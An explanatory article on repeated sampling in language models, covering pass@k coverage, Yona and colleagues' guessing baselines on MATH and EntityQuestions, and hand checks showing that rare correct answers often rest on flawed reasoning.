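# Guessing baselines for repeated sampling: Gal Yona and coauthors on inference scaling

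## Repeated sampling and coverage in mid-2024

Repeated sampling is a way to get more correct answers from a language model without training it further. The user asks the model the same question many times, each time from scratch. This uses more inference compute, which is the computation a trained model uses to answer. In July 2024, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) reported results in *Large Language Monkeys* for Pythia-160M, a very small model, on a sample of problems from MATH, a benchmark of hard mathematics questions. The model solved 0.27% of the problems with one attempt at each and 57% with 10,000 attempts at each.

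The jump is hard to reconcile with the model's size and low success rate. Pythia-160M has 160 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 400 times fewer than the largest model in the same experiments. With a success rate of 0.27%, it would typically need about three passes through the 128 sampled problems to get one right. Yet 57% coverage is 73 problems. Even tiny models may have abilities that show only after enough attempts. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) considered this explanation but conjectured instead that guessing explains part of the gain. Judging between the two explanations first requires knowing what the 57% counts.

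### What counts as a solved problem

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked. At any temperature above zero, the same question can produce a different text on every run. Brown and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for MATH and put five worked examples before each problem. The attempts were independent, so the model had no access to its earlier attempts and received no feedback on them.

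When a model attempts a mathematics problem, it usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then gives a final answer. The grading program extracts the final answer and compares only that with the answer key, so nonsensical reasoning gets the same mark as a sound derivation if both lead to the same answer.

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Researchers who work on code generation call it pass@k. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) described it as the score of the best of k samples, assuming an oracle picks the best one. An oracle verifier is a checker that already knows the right answer and so recognises any attempt that reaches it. On MATH, the oracle is the answer key. Nobody has an answer key for an unsolved problem, so coverage on MATH is an upper limit on what a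 working system could achieve.

A model that gives every possible text some probability above zero will, with unlimited attempts, eventually produce every correct answer and so reach full coverage. The title of the 2024 paper alludes to this through the infinite monkey theorem, by which a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random forever will almost surely type the works of Shakespeare. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues explain the comparison in *Monkey Business*, the page that accompanies their released samples. They accepted this consequence of unlimited sampling and held that repeated sampling is useful only if coverage rises within an affordable budget.

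### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k attempts per problem and see whether any is right. The result is noisy, because one lucky or unlucky draw can flip a problem from unsolved to solved. Chen and colleagues, who needed the measure for OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, proposed a steadier method, and Brown and colleagues adopted it. Draw a larger number of samples N for each problem, count how many are correct (c), and compute

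pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The denominator counts every possible set of k samples from the N. The numerator counts the sets that contain only wrong samples. Their ratio is therefore the chance that a random set of k contains no correct answer, and one minus that ratio is the chance that it contains at least one. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

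If one of N = 1,000 samples for a problem is correct, a random set of k = 100 leaves it out with probability 900/1,000, so the ratio is 0.9 and pass@100 is 0.1. With ten correct samples, pass@100 rises to about 0.65. Chen and colleagues showed that calculating pass@k directly from the observed success rate gives a biased estimate. With one correct sample, that rate is 0.001, and the calculation 1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 gives 0.095 instead of 0.1.

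At k = N, the formula returns 1 for any problem with at least one correct sample. So in the 10,000-attempt figure for Pythia-160M, a problem the model got right once counts as much as one it got right every time.

The figure also shows that successes were spread unevenly across problems. If every problem had the same 0.27% chance of success per attempt, 1,000 attempts would have solved about 93% of them and 10,000 practically all, but 43% of the problems had no correct sample at all. In 2025, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, explained how this unevenness affects the coverage curve. On a problem with success chance p, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, and the Pythia samples on MATH followed this pattern on each problem. Average coverage rises far more slowly because a benchmark contains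 a long tail of problems with extremely small p. Some of these are solved after a hundred attempts and others after ten thousand, so coverage keeps rising over several orders of magnitude of k. This explains the shape of the curve, but not why a weak model would have a one-in-a-thousand chance on a hard problem in the first place.

### Five tasks, up to 10,000 attempts

Brown and colleagues ran the experiment on five benchmarks, which differ a good deal in what an attempt must achieve.

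| Task | Problems | What the model produces | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 128 | Answer to a grade-school word problem | Answer key |
| MATH | 128 | Answer to a harder mathematics problem | Answer key |
| MiniF2F-MATH | 130 | Formal proof in the language Lean 4 | Lean's proof checker |
| CodeContests | 140 | Python program for a programming contest | Hidden test cases |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | Edit that resolves a reported issue in real software | The software's own unit tests |

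On the first four tasks, they drew 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had released that spring. Coverage rose smoothly on every task. In many cases the growth was roughly log-linear, with each tenfold increase in attempts adding about the same number of percentage points until coverage neared its ceiling. With enough attempts, both Llama models passed the single-attempt score of GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models available, on all four tasks.

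Brown and colleagues described the curves with the formula c ≈ exp(a·k^b), where c is coverage, k is the number of samples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Brown's Oxford thesis, *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (2025), gives a = −1.33 and b = −0.43 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. With these constants, the formula gives coverage of 26% at k = 1, 83% at k = 100 and about 97% at k = 10,000. The observed values at the two larger budgets were 82.9% and 98.44%. In the thesis, fits made from 1,000 samples per problem forecast coverage at 10,000 samples with an average error of 2.53%. Brown excluded the formal proofs from that average, and on those the forecast for the 8B model missed by 19 points.

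The result with the most obvious practical value came from SWE-bench Lite. Each attempt there is a whole session in which the model searches a codebase, opens files and writes an edit, so Brown and colleagues stopped at 250 attempts per issue. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, resolved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time resolved 43%. (By the time of the thesis, that record had risen to 55%, which removed nearly all of the lead.) The comparison is somewhat biased toward repeated sampling, because the 56% counts an issue as resolved if any of 250 edits passes the benchmark's tests, which the model could not consult, while the 43% comes from a system that submitted only one edit per issue. About 11% of the issues also had tests that could give different results for the same edit, although the trend was the same after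 Brown and colleagues removed those issues. Repeated sampling also compared well on cost. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model resolved 29.62% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o resolved 24.00% for $39.

The Pythia result came from a second round of experiments, which used a wider range of models but only MATH and CodeContests. Small models often showed the steepest gains. Google's Gemma-2B, for example, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests over 10,000 attempts. The exception was the Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and all scored zero on CodeContests at every budget.

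Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia's training data contained too little code. They may well be right, though they did not test this. But the two benchmarks also differ in how easily an attempt can succeed by accident. A contest program has to give the expected output on every hidden test case, while an attempt at a MATH problem only has to end in the right expression, often a short number. If 10,000 attempts at MATH problems uncovered a general problem-solving ability in Pythia-160M, it is a little surprising that no Pythia model, even one 75 times larger, showed any such ability on the more strictly checked contest problems.

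### Coverage without a way to choose

A correct attempt among 10,000 is of little use to someone who wants an answer until something identifies it. Proof checkers and test suites can do this. On GSM8K and MATH, where a real user would have no answer key, Brown and colleagues instead tried three common selection methods. The first, majority voting, returns the most frequent final answer. The second uses a reward model, a separate model trained to score the quality of answers, and chooses the attempt with the highest score. The third is majority voting with each vote weighted by its reward-model score.

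All three selection methods plateaued at around 100 samples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose by more than 15 points, from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. The accuracy of the selection method that gained the most over that range rose by less than one point, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Majority voting misses the late gains in coverage because they come from problems on which the right answer turns up once in hundreds or thousands of attempts, and an answer that rare never wins a vote. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, reanalysed the released GSM8K samples in June 2026 and found that coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 100% while the majority vote stayed at 87%. They also proved more generally that, as samples accumulate, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right.

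Selection works better when the model can produce evidence about its own attempts. In his thesis, Brown built a system for SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the software benchmark. For each issue, the model wrote ten candidate edits as well as test scripts. At least one candidate was correct for 69.8% of issues, and the system picked a correct one for 57.4%.

Tests can also be wrong, however. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests test suites on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and some of those solutions failed on 35 of 122 problems. For repeated sampling, accepting wrong solutions matters more than rejecting correct ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* argues that if a checker sometimes accepts wrong solutions, more sampling cannot lower the rate at which it does so, which limits accuracy however large the sampling budget. If the aim is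 a valid solution, an answer key that checks only the last line can also accept wrong ones.

### Were the correct answers reasoned?

Brown and colleagues noted that if a model wrote nonsense and then reached the right number by chance, picking out its correct attempts might be no easier than solving the problem from the start. So they read 105 chains of thought by hand, all from samples in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the listed answer to a GSM8K problem. They chose problems from four bands of difficulty and read three chains for each.

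Of the 105 chains, 96 (just over 90%) were valid and six were not. The other three were for a horse-race betting problem with a wrong answer key. The key gives an average loss of $3 per race, but the correct figure is $3.50. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never answered $3 in 10,000 attempts. The smaller model did so at least three times, and the grader marked it correct each time.

Among problems the model solved less than 10% of the time, 11 of 15 chains were valid, or 11 of 12 excluding the faulty problem. Even the rare successes mostly came from sound reasoning for this model on this benchmark. But GSM8K is the easier of the two mathematics benchmarks, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got about 77% of it right on a single attempt, by Bay and Yearick's count, so few of its correct answers would have depended on lucky guesses.

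Brown got a different result when he extended the check to MATH for the thesis. He read correct samples from both Llama models and sorted them by how often the model solved the problem. Every chain he read was valid on problems the model solved more than half the time, but only a third were valid on problems it solved less than 10% of the time. The flawed chains were coherent and ended in the right answer, but they relied on a false assumption or a miscalculation. Those hard problems are the ones that large sample budgets add to coverage. Neither round of checking included a Pythia model, and Pythia-160M's single-attempt success rate on MATH was about a hundred times lower than that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the weaker of the two Llamas.

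## October 2024: how the guessing baselines work

If a benchmark's answers come mostly from a short list of common values, a model can succeed over many attempts without solving anything. Suppose a model ignores the question and answers 17 in one attempt out of 200. Over 1,000 attempts at a problem whose answer happens to be 17, it has a 99.3% chance of being right at least once. Pythia-160M also showed a tiny success rate per attempt that added up to high coverage on MATH.

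Gal Yona and Roee Aharoni of Google Research, Omer Levy of Google DeepMind, and Or Honovich of Tel Aviv University and Google Research conjectured that this effect explains part of the gain from repeated sampling. They thought that the final answers to questions in standard benchmarks were heavily skewed towards a few common ones. They were also concerned about training, because developers often train a model on its own correct attempts, and a lucky guess brings faulty reasoning into the training data.

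### How MATH answers cluster

Yona and colleagues counted how often each final answer appears in MATH's training set, which has 7,500 problems separate from the test problems. The ten most frequent answers, in order, are 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 8, 0, 12 and 10. Of the top 100, 85 are integers, including every whole number from 0 to 42, and the rest are 13 simple fractions, √2 and √3. The numbers 60, 90 and 120 rank above 26, probably because they are common angles in degrees. Answers further down the list are more varied, and only 48.9% of the top 1,000 are integers.

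In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (September 2026), Wang, Basu and colleagues calculated how many problems the common answers account for, which this ranking does not show. The answer 2 alone is right for 2.69% of the training problems, the ten most common answers cover 20.6%, and the top 100 cover about half. The 20.6% is the share someone would get right by trying all ten answers on every problem. Wang and colleagues describe it as the accuracy of picking at random from the ten, but a random pick would be right only about 2% of the time.

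Wang and colleagues also sorted the answers into 11 categories by their written form. They could extract a final answer from the official solution for 7,399 of the 7,500 problems. They ignored the subject of the problem, so 5 was a small integer in both geometry and arithmetic. If a category had a limited number of possible answers, S, they took the chance of guessing correctly as 1/S. They called a category "bounded" if that chance was at least 0.5%, which was true of five categories.

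| Form of the answer | Training problems | Possible answers (S) | Chance per guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer from −10 to 10 | 1,806 | 21 | 4.76% |
| Other integer from −100 to 100 | 1,701 | 201 | 0.50% |
| Simple fraction | 556 | about 100 | 1.00% |
| Option from a listed set | 46 | about 5 | 20.00% |
| Percentage | 31 | 101 | 0.99% |

Together these make up 4,140 problems, or 56% of the total. The share falls with difficulty, from 69.2% at the easiest of MATH's five levels to 45.9% at the hardest.

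The 56% figure is rough. The second category reaches the threshold only by rounding, since 1/201 is 0.4975%, and without it the total would drop to 33%. However, the 201 includes the 21 small integers that already have their own category, and leaving them out gives 1/180, or 0.56%, which is over the threshold. The calculation also assumes that the guesser knows what form the answer takes. On the other hand, it treats all 1,206 larger-integer answers as impossible to guess, although 120, 144 and 150 are among the 100 most common answers.

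Wang and colleagues made this count because of a problem they saw in GRPO, a widely used training method. In GRPO, a model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training reinforces the correct ones, giving more weight to a correct attempt the rarer it is. A single success in 16 attempts counts about 3.9 times as much as each success when eight of the 16 succeed, even if it was a lucky guess. Wang and colleagues tried giving every correct attempt the same weight. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, from 29.53% to 35.43%, but lowered it on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, from 56.60% to 53.60%. Rare successes on MATH may therefore be worth learning from even if some are guesses, though the test used only one small model.

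### Three ways to use k attempts

Yona and colleagues compared three strategies, each with k attempts, to measure how much guessing could contribute. The first is ordinary model sampling, as in Brown and colleagues' experiments. Yona and colleagues estimated its coverage from 1,000 samples per problem.

The second strategy, TRAINCOUNTS, uses no model. It takes three steps:

1. Count how often each final answer occurs in the training set.
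2. Rank the answers from most to least frequent.
3. Submit the first k answers on the list for every test problem.

A problem counts as solved if its correct answer is among the k guesses. The guesses are the same for every problem and involve no chance, so TRAINCOUNTS has one exact score for each k.

Suppose a test set has four problems with the answers 2, 12, 17 and 729. The ten most common training answers include 2 and 12, so TRAINCOUNTS has 50% coverage at k = 10. The number 17 is 25th on the list, so coverage rises to 75% at k = 25. It is still 75% at k = 100, because 729 is not among the 100 most common answers.

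MIXTURE(M), the third strategy, starts with M answers from the model and fills the remaining k − M attempts with the most common training answers. With k = 100 and M = 10, each problem gets ten model answers and the top 90 guesses. In the four-problem example, the guesses solve the first three problems. If the model answers 729 at least once in its ten attempts at the fourth, coverage is 100%. Since the result depends on which ten answers the model gives, Yona and colleagues averaged over many random selections from its 1,000 samples. They used M = 1, 5 and 10.

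Yona and coauthors designed MIXTURE(M) to test the idea that a model either "knows" an answer or can do little better than an informed guess. If so, the correct answers that a model knows should appear within the first few samples, and guessing from a fixed list should do about as well as the model from then on. At k = 1,000, MIXTURE(10) uses 1% as many model samples as ordinary sampling.

Yona and colleagues used TRAINCOUNTS only as a baseline for evaluating repeated sampling, and stressed that they were not proposing it as a way to answer questions. It would be useless for that because it produces the same list for every question, and only an answer key can show which entry is right.

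### Normalised coverage

Coverage rises with k for both the model and TRAINCOUNTS, so a rising curve for the model does not show that it is doing better than the list. Yona and colleagues therefore calculated

normalised coverage = (model − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where "model" is the model's coverage with k attempts and "baseline" is the coverage of TRAINCOUNTS with k guesses. The bottom of the fraction is the share of problems that TRAINCOUNTS leaves unsolved.

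Suppose the baseline is 60%. A model with 80% coverage has gained 20 of the 40 available points, so its normalised coverage is 0.5. A model that solves every problem scores 1. A model with 60% coverage scores 0 because it solves as many problems as the list does, and a model with 40% coverage scores −0.5.

A model's normalised coverage can fall while its ordinary coverage rises. If the model's coverage rises from 30% to 50% between k = 10 and k = 100 while the baseline's rises from 20% to 60%, normalised coverage drops from 0.125 to −0.25. Normalised coverage has a maximum of 1 but no fixed minimum, and when the baseline is high, a moderate shortfall produces a large negative number. With a baseline of 90%, for example, a model at 60% scores −3.

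A model can score zero without guessing, because normalised coverage compares how many problems were solved, not which ones. In the four-problem example at k = 10, TRAINCOUNTS solves the problems with the answers 2 and 12. A model that solved only the other two would also have 50% coverage, and therefore a normalised coverage of zero, even though TRAINCOUNTS missed both of those problems.

### Guessing 1, 2, 3 and so on

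TRAINCOUNTS uses the frequency of each answer in the training set, which a model may not know. To measure how much this information helps, Yona and colleagues ran a control that guesses the first k positive integers. TRAINCOUNTS outperforms the control only from about k = 100, by which point its list includes common fractions and negative numbers.

The two lists are quite similar at that point, because 69 of the 100 most common training answers are whole numbers from 1 to 100. Counting upwards can be faster. It reaches 17 on the 17th guess, while TRAINCOUNTS needs 25 guesses. For budgets of up to about 100 attempts, then, the training statistics add little to the knowledge that answers to mathematics problems tend to be small whole numbers.

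TRAINCOUNTS also does not use the question, which any model has. A person guessing at a probability problem would try fractions between 0 and 1, not 12. A model could therefore beat TRAINCOUNTS just by recognising what kind of answer a question requires.

### Distinct guesses and repeated draws

One advantage of TRAINCOUNTS is that it never repeats a guess, while a model that makes independent attempts often does. If the answer to a problem is equally likely to be any of 100 values, trying each value once is certain to find it within 100 guesses. Picking a value at random 100 times succeeds only about 63% of the time, because the probability of missing on every pick is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Reaching 95% would take about 300 random picks.

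A model can fall below TRAINCOUNTS, and so get a negative score, simply because it repeats answers, even if it is no worse than a random guesser. With 50 attempts at such problems, the list would cover 50% and random picking 39.5%, for a normalised coverage of −0.21, although both use the same information about the answers.

Real models often repeat their answers. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, drew a large number of samples from two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and found fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average. For *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), researchers from ETH Zürich and other institutions drew 100 samples per problem from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on 100 MATH-500 problems. They sampled at a temperature of 1.2, twice the temperature Brown and colleagues used on MATH, and got 21.5 distinct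 answers per problem on average.

Some of this repetition does no harm, since a model that gives the right answer 90 times out of 100 would gain nothing from more variety. But repeating a wrong answer wastes an attempt. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in 24 independent attempts at each MATH-500 problem. They found that 45.7% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem, as did 47.4% of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's.

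Yona and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch and explained that they chose distinct guesses to show how useful repeated sampling is and where it falls short. This choice is reasonable for measuring what a user gets from k attempts, since a repeated answer uses up an attempt just as a new one does. It is less suitable for deciding whether a model reasons, because the score depends on both what the model knows and how varied its answers are.

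They also expected that sampling methods designed to produce more varied answers might beat the baselines by a wider margin. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* provides some evidence that variety matters. On 50 GSM8K questions, ten ordinary samples from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct included a correct answer 92.5% of the time. Picking ten from a pool of 100 samples, favouring different final answers, raised this to 97.5%. This selection did not make the model better at mathematics. The model still had to generate all 100 samples, so the method reduced the number of answers to check but not the inference compute.

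## What the baselines showed on mathematics and factual questions

For the mathematics experiment, Yona and colleagues reused Brown and colleagues' samples for 128 MATH test problems, which came from models in the Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia families. Budgets went up to 1,000 attempts, a tenth of the original maximum. Yona and colleagues left out GSM8K because about ten samples are already enough for high coverage there.

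TRAINCOUNTS, the fixed list of common training answers, had 73% coverage with 1,000 guesses.

### Pythia models fell below the list

All eight Pythia models had lower coverage than TRAINCOUNTS. This largely explains the puzzling result for Pythia-160M, which reached 57% on these problems with 10,000 attempts, while TRAINCOUNTS reached 73% with 1,000.

The list never repeats a guess, but that does not explain the gap. Suppose someone drew 10,000 answers at random from the roughly 7,400 in the training set, with repeats allowed. An answer that occurs only once in the set would have a 74% chance of being drawn, and the common ones would be almost certain to be. By a rough estimate, these guesses would solve at least two thirds of the problems, still more than Pythia-160M solved.

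Pythia-12B, the largest model in the family, came much closer to the list. Brown's thesis gives a fitted coverage curve for it on these problems, with an average error of about two percentage points. The table compares that curve with the share of problems that the most common training answers solve. The list's first three figures come from Wang and colleagues' count of MATH's training problems, and the last is for the 128 test problems.

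| Attempts | Pythia-12B (fitted curve) | Most common training answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 17% | 20.6% |
| 100 | 46% | about 50% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 73% |

The two columns are similar at every budget, but Pythia-12B was probably doing more than blind guessing. A hundred answers drawn at random from the training set, with repeats allowed, would solve roughly 30% of problems, well below the model's 46%. The model's samples also include repeats, so it must be using some information from the question.

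Pythia-12B might also overtake the list at larger budgets. Its fitted curve reaches about 86% at 10,000 attempts, while the list runs out before then because the training set has only 7,500 problems. Yona and colleagues said they stopped at 1,000 attempts for efficiency and this did not affect their conclusions. The latter claim seems right for Pythia-160M, but for Pythia-12B it depends on how many test answers appear anywhere in the training set, which they did not report.

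A model's size alone does not determine whether it beats the list. Gemma-2B has about a sixth as many parameters as Pythia-12B, yet its fitted curve gives 84% coverage at 1,000 attempts.

### Are ten samples nearly enough?

The Llama models clearly beat TRAINCOUNTS, so Yona and colleagues asked whether most of the benefit came from the first few samples. They tested MIXTURE(10), which takes ten answers from the model and the rest from the list. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct at k = 1,000, it achieved 91% coverage, compared with 97% when all 1,000 answers came from the model. Yona and colleagues reported that the mixture recovered 93% of the "coverage gains" with 1% of the compute.

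The 93% is the ratio of the two coverage figures, 91/97, so it measures a share of total coverage rather than of a gain. By the same calculation, TRAINCOUNTS would recover 75% of the "gains" without using a model. The natural starting point for measuring a gain here is the 73% that guessing achieves by itself. Sampling adds 24 points to that and the mixture adds 18, so the mixture recovers 75% of the gain.

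The table gives the same calculation for both Llama models at k = 1,000. The last four rows are calculated from the paper's rounded percentages, so they are approximate.

| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of TRAINCOUNTS | 73% | 73% |
| Coverage of MIXTURE(10) | 87% | 91% |
| Coverage of model sampling | 94% | 97% |
| Share of the gain over guessing that MIXTURE(10) recovers | 67% | 75% |
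| Normalised coverage of MIXTURE(10) | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Normalised coverage of model sampling | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Problems left unsolved, MIXTURE(10) and sampling | 13% and 6% | 9% and 3% |

For the 70B model, the mixture left three times as many problems unsolved as full sampling did, a difference of about eight problems out of 128. Whether ten samples are nearly enough therefore depends on the purpose. They give high coverage with little compute, but they miss many of the hardest problems, which are the main reason to draw a thousand samples.

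Yona and colleagues suggested that a model either knows an answer or can only guess. If so, samples after the first ten should help about as much as the same number of guesses. By Brown's fitted curves, the 70B model reaches about 77% coverage with ten samples. Another 990 samples add 20 points, while 990 guesses from the list add 14. The 8B model starts at about 61%, and gains 33 points from the samples or 26 from the guesses. Guessing therefore achieves 70–80% of the improvement from further sampling, which is a lot for a method that ignores the question, but both models still did better by continuing to sample.

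The mixture comes closer to matching the models at smaller budgets. At k = 100, MIXTURE(10) equalled the 8B model's 83% coverage, and with the 70B model it reached 90%, compared with 93% for the model alone. Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, the 8B model gained 11 points while its mixture gained four. By then the most common answers on the list are used up, and each remaining guess is less likely to be right.

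### Factual questions

The second experiment used questions that models answered directly, without a chain of thought. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a benchmark that Christopher Sciavolino and colleagues introduced in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) to test systems that search for relevant passages of text. The benchmark uses templates to turn facts from Wikidata, a public database, into questions. Each fact connects two items by a relation, such as "place of birth" or "creator". Yona and colleagues picked 128 questions across all 24 relations in the benchmark, about five per relation.

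Yona and coauthors tested Gemini-Flash, Gemini-1.5-Pro and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each model gave 1,000 answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. The prompt included five examples from the same relation, such as which position the footballer Diego Rivero plays, with the answer "midfielder".

Factual answers can be worded in several ways, so Yona and colleagues scored them by word overlap. The score, called F1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers. They accepted any answer that scored above 0.5. For example, if the correct answer is "New York City", "New York" scores 0.8 and passes. The rule can also accept wrong answers, since "John Adams" gets the same score when the correct answer is his son, "John Quincy Adams". Yona and colleagues acknowledged that the rule could reject correct answers that were phrased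 differently or were more or less specific, but found it reliable when they checked answers by hand.

At large k, the TRAINCOUNTS list beat all four models, including Gemini-1.5-Pro, and the mixture beat both the models and the list. Compared with the MATH results, these results better fit the idea that a model either knows an answer or guesses. The model's first few samples include facts that it knows and the list lacks, but after that the list is a better source of new answers.

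The results varied widely between relations, mainly because some have far fewer possible answers than others. The training set has 52 distinct answers for the position a player plays, so the list covers them all in 52 guesses. It has 9,608 for the relation between parents and their children, so a thousand guesses cover about a tenth of them, and the names of one person's children are seldom correct for someone else.

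Yona and colleagues compared Gemini-Flash with TRAINCOUNTS on six relations. TRAINCOUNTS did better on the two with the fewest distinct answers, playing position and country of origin. The model did better on the two with the most, spouses and children. The result depends on how many test answers also appear in the training set, which is closely but not perfectly related to the number of distinct answers.

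TRAINCOUNTS also works differently on EntityQuestions than on MATH. It counts answers separately for each relation, so it lists playing positions for a question about a player's position and countries for a question about origin. Yona and colleagues describe their baseline as guessing that ignores the question, but here that is true only within a relation, because the relation determines what kind of answer the baseline guesses.

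This makes it a more demanding test of knowledge. Recognising what kind of answer a question needs can help a model against the MATH list, but not on EntityQuestions, where the model has to know something about the particular person or place. The difference also makes the two experiments hard to compare. A MATH list that took the type of question into account would probably have scored above 73%, which would have reduced the Llama models' lead.

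### Ten correct answers from Pythia-12B

Coverage cannot show how a model reached an answer, so Yona and colleagues also read some chains of thought. They expected a model that scored below the baseline to often reach right answers through wrong reasoning. They read ten samples that the grader had marked correct from Pythia-12B, the best of the models below the baseline, and found wrong reasoning in nine.

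In one of the problems, two cyclists, Josh and Mike, live 13 miles apart and ride towards each other. When they meet, Josh has ridden for twice as long as Mike at four-fifths of Mike's speed. The problem is to find how far Mike has ridden. If Mike has covered x miles, Josh has covered 2 × 4/5 × x, or 1.6x. Together they have covered 2.6x = 13 miles, so Mike has ridden 5 miles.

Pythia-12B also answered 5. Its solution first gives Josh's distance as 2 · 5 = 10 miles, although nothing in the problem supplies the 5. The next step is that if Mike rode x miles, he rode 4x miles, so 10 = 4x. The solution then gives x = 5, but the equation gives 2.5. The two distances also add up to 15 miles instead of 13. The answer 5 is the fifth most common in MATH's training set.

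Nine of the ten problems have correct answers among the 100 most common training answers, compared with about half of all training problems. Guessing would produce this pattern, although easier problems also tend to have common answers. The exception is a problem on inverse proportion whose answer is 73.5. The model's reasoning is wrong there as well, but its last line contains the right expression, 42 · 56/32, which is unlikely to be a blind guess.

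The nine errors also differ in seriousness. In a problem that asks for √27 rounded up minus √26 rounded down, the model replaces √26 with √27. Both round down to 5, so the error doesn't change the answer. Another of the nine may not belong in the sample. The problem asks for the sum of three digits, which is 14, but the printed solution ends in 1729. Either the paper contains a misprint or the grader accepted a wrong answer. Without this problem, the count would be eight out of nine.

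Yona and colleagues contrasted their result with the earlier check of 105 chains, over 90% of which were valid. That check used a different model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) and a different benchmark (GSM8K), so the contrast cannot show which difference mattered more.

Brown's thesis helps separate the two because it includes hand checks of Llama solutions to MATH problems. It does not cite *Keep Guessing?* or appear to respond to its criticism, but the results are relevant to it. For MATH problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved in 0.1% to 1% of attempts, Brown read ten samples with correct answers and found valid reasoning in only one, the same proportion as for Pythia-12B. For the 70B model, four out of ten had valid reasoning.

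A model's success rate on a problem therefore seems to matter at least as much as which model it is. The 8B model pulled ahead of MIXTURE(10) between 100 and 1,000 attempts, the range in which a model typically first solves problems with success rates of 0.1% to 1%. Its lead there does not mean that it solved the extra problems soundly. Brown concluded that turning all of the added coverage into usable answers may be difficult on some tasks.

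*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar problem in newer models, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It compared automatic grading with human grading of the full solution and found a gap between the two at every number of samples tested. On AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, general-purpose models reached right answers through faulty reasoning more often than models specialised in mathematics did. A blind guess on AIME would rarely succeed, so faulty reasoning can also produce right answers in ways other than guessing, such as when a model skips steps.

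### Limits of the experiments

The samples were small. The 73% for TRAINCOUNTS comes from 128 problems, so it has a margin of error of about eight points as an estimate for all of MATH. Comparisons between strategies are more reliable because they all use the same problems. The results for individual relations and those from ten chains of thought by a single model are less certain.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and stronger ones would gain less from either sampling or guessing. Yona and colleagues excluded GSM8K because models solved most of it within ten attempts, and MATH would become unsuitable too if a model did the same on it.

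Both benchmarks also have short answers that are easy to list. Yona and colleagues said that TRAINCOUNTS does not directly apply to longer or free-form answers, but they expected most of their observations to hold. They gave the example "Which land mammal has the longest tail?" The answer, giraffe, is not common in that dataset's training answers, but someone could reach it by going through the land mammals they know.

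This is plausible for questions with a limited set of possible answers. But the guesser must understand the question well enough to choose the right category and know what belongs in it, so this strategy would be much better informed than the one Yona and coauthors tested on MATH. They left designing such a baseline to future work. Listing common answers would help little with writing a computer program or a formal proof, and their experiments included neither task.

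## 2025 and 2026: separating reasoning from lucky answers

Yona and colleagues warned that training a model on its own correct attempts can reward solutions that are "right for the wrong reasons", like nine of the ten Pythia-12B solutions they read. They suggested comparing a model's coverage with that of a list of common answers to see how likely this is.

The warning applies to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method behind much of the recent progress in reasoning models. RLVR rewards an attempt if an automatic check, such as an answer key or unit tests, marks it correct. In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether RLVR teaches a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the evidence was coverage at large k, so the dispute came to depend on how many correct answers were lucky.

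### Base models catch up at large k

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared base models with the same models after RLVR. The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points with 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

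They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training. The table gives its coverage on 821 held-out olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH-500, k = 1 | MATH-500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
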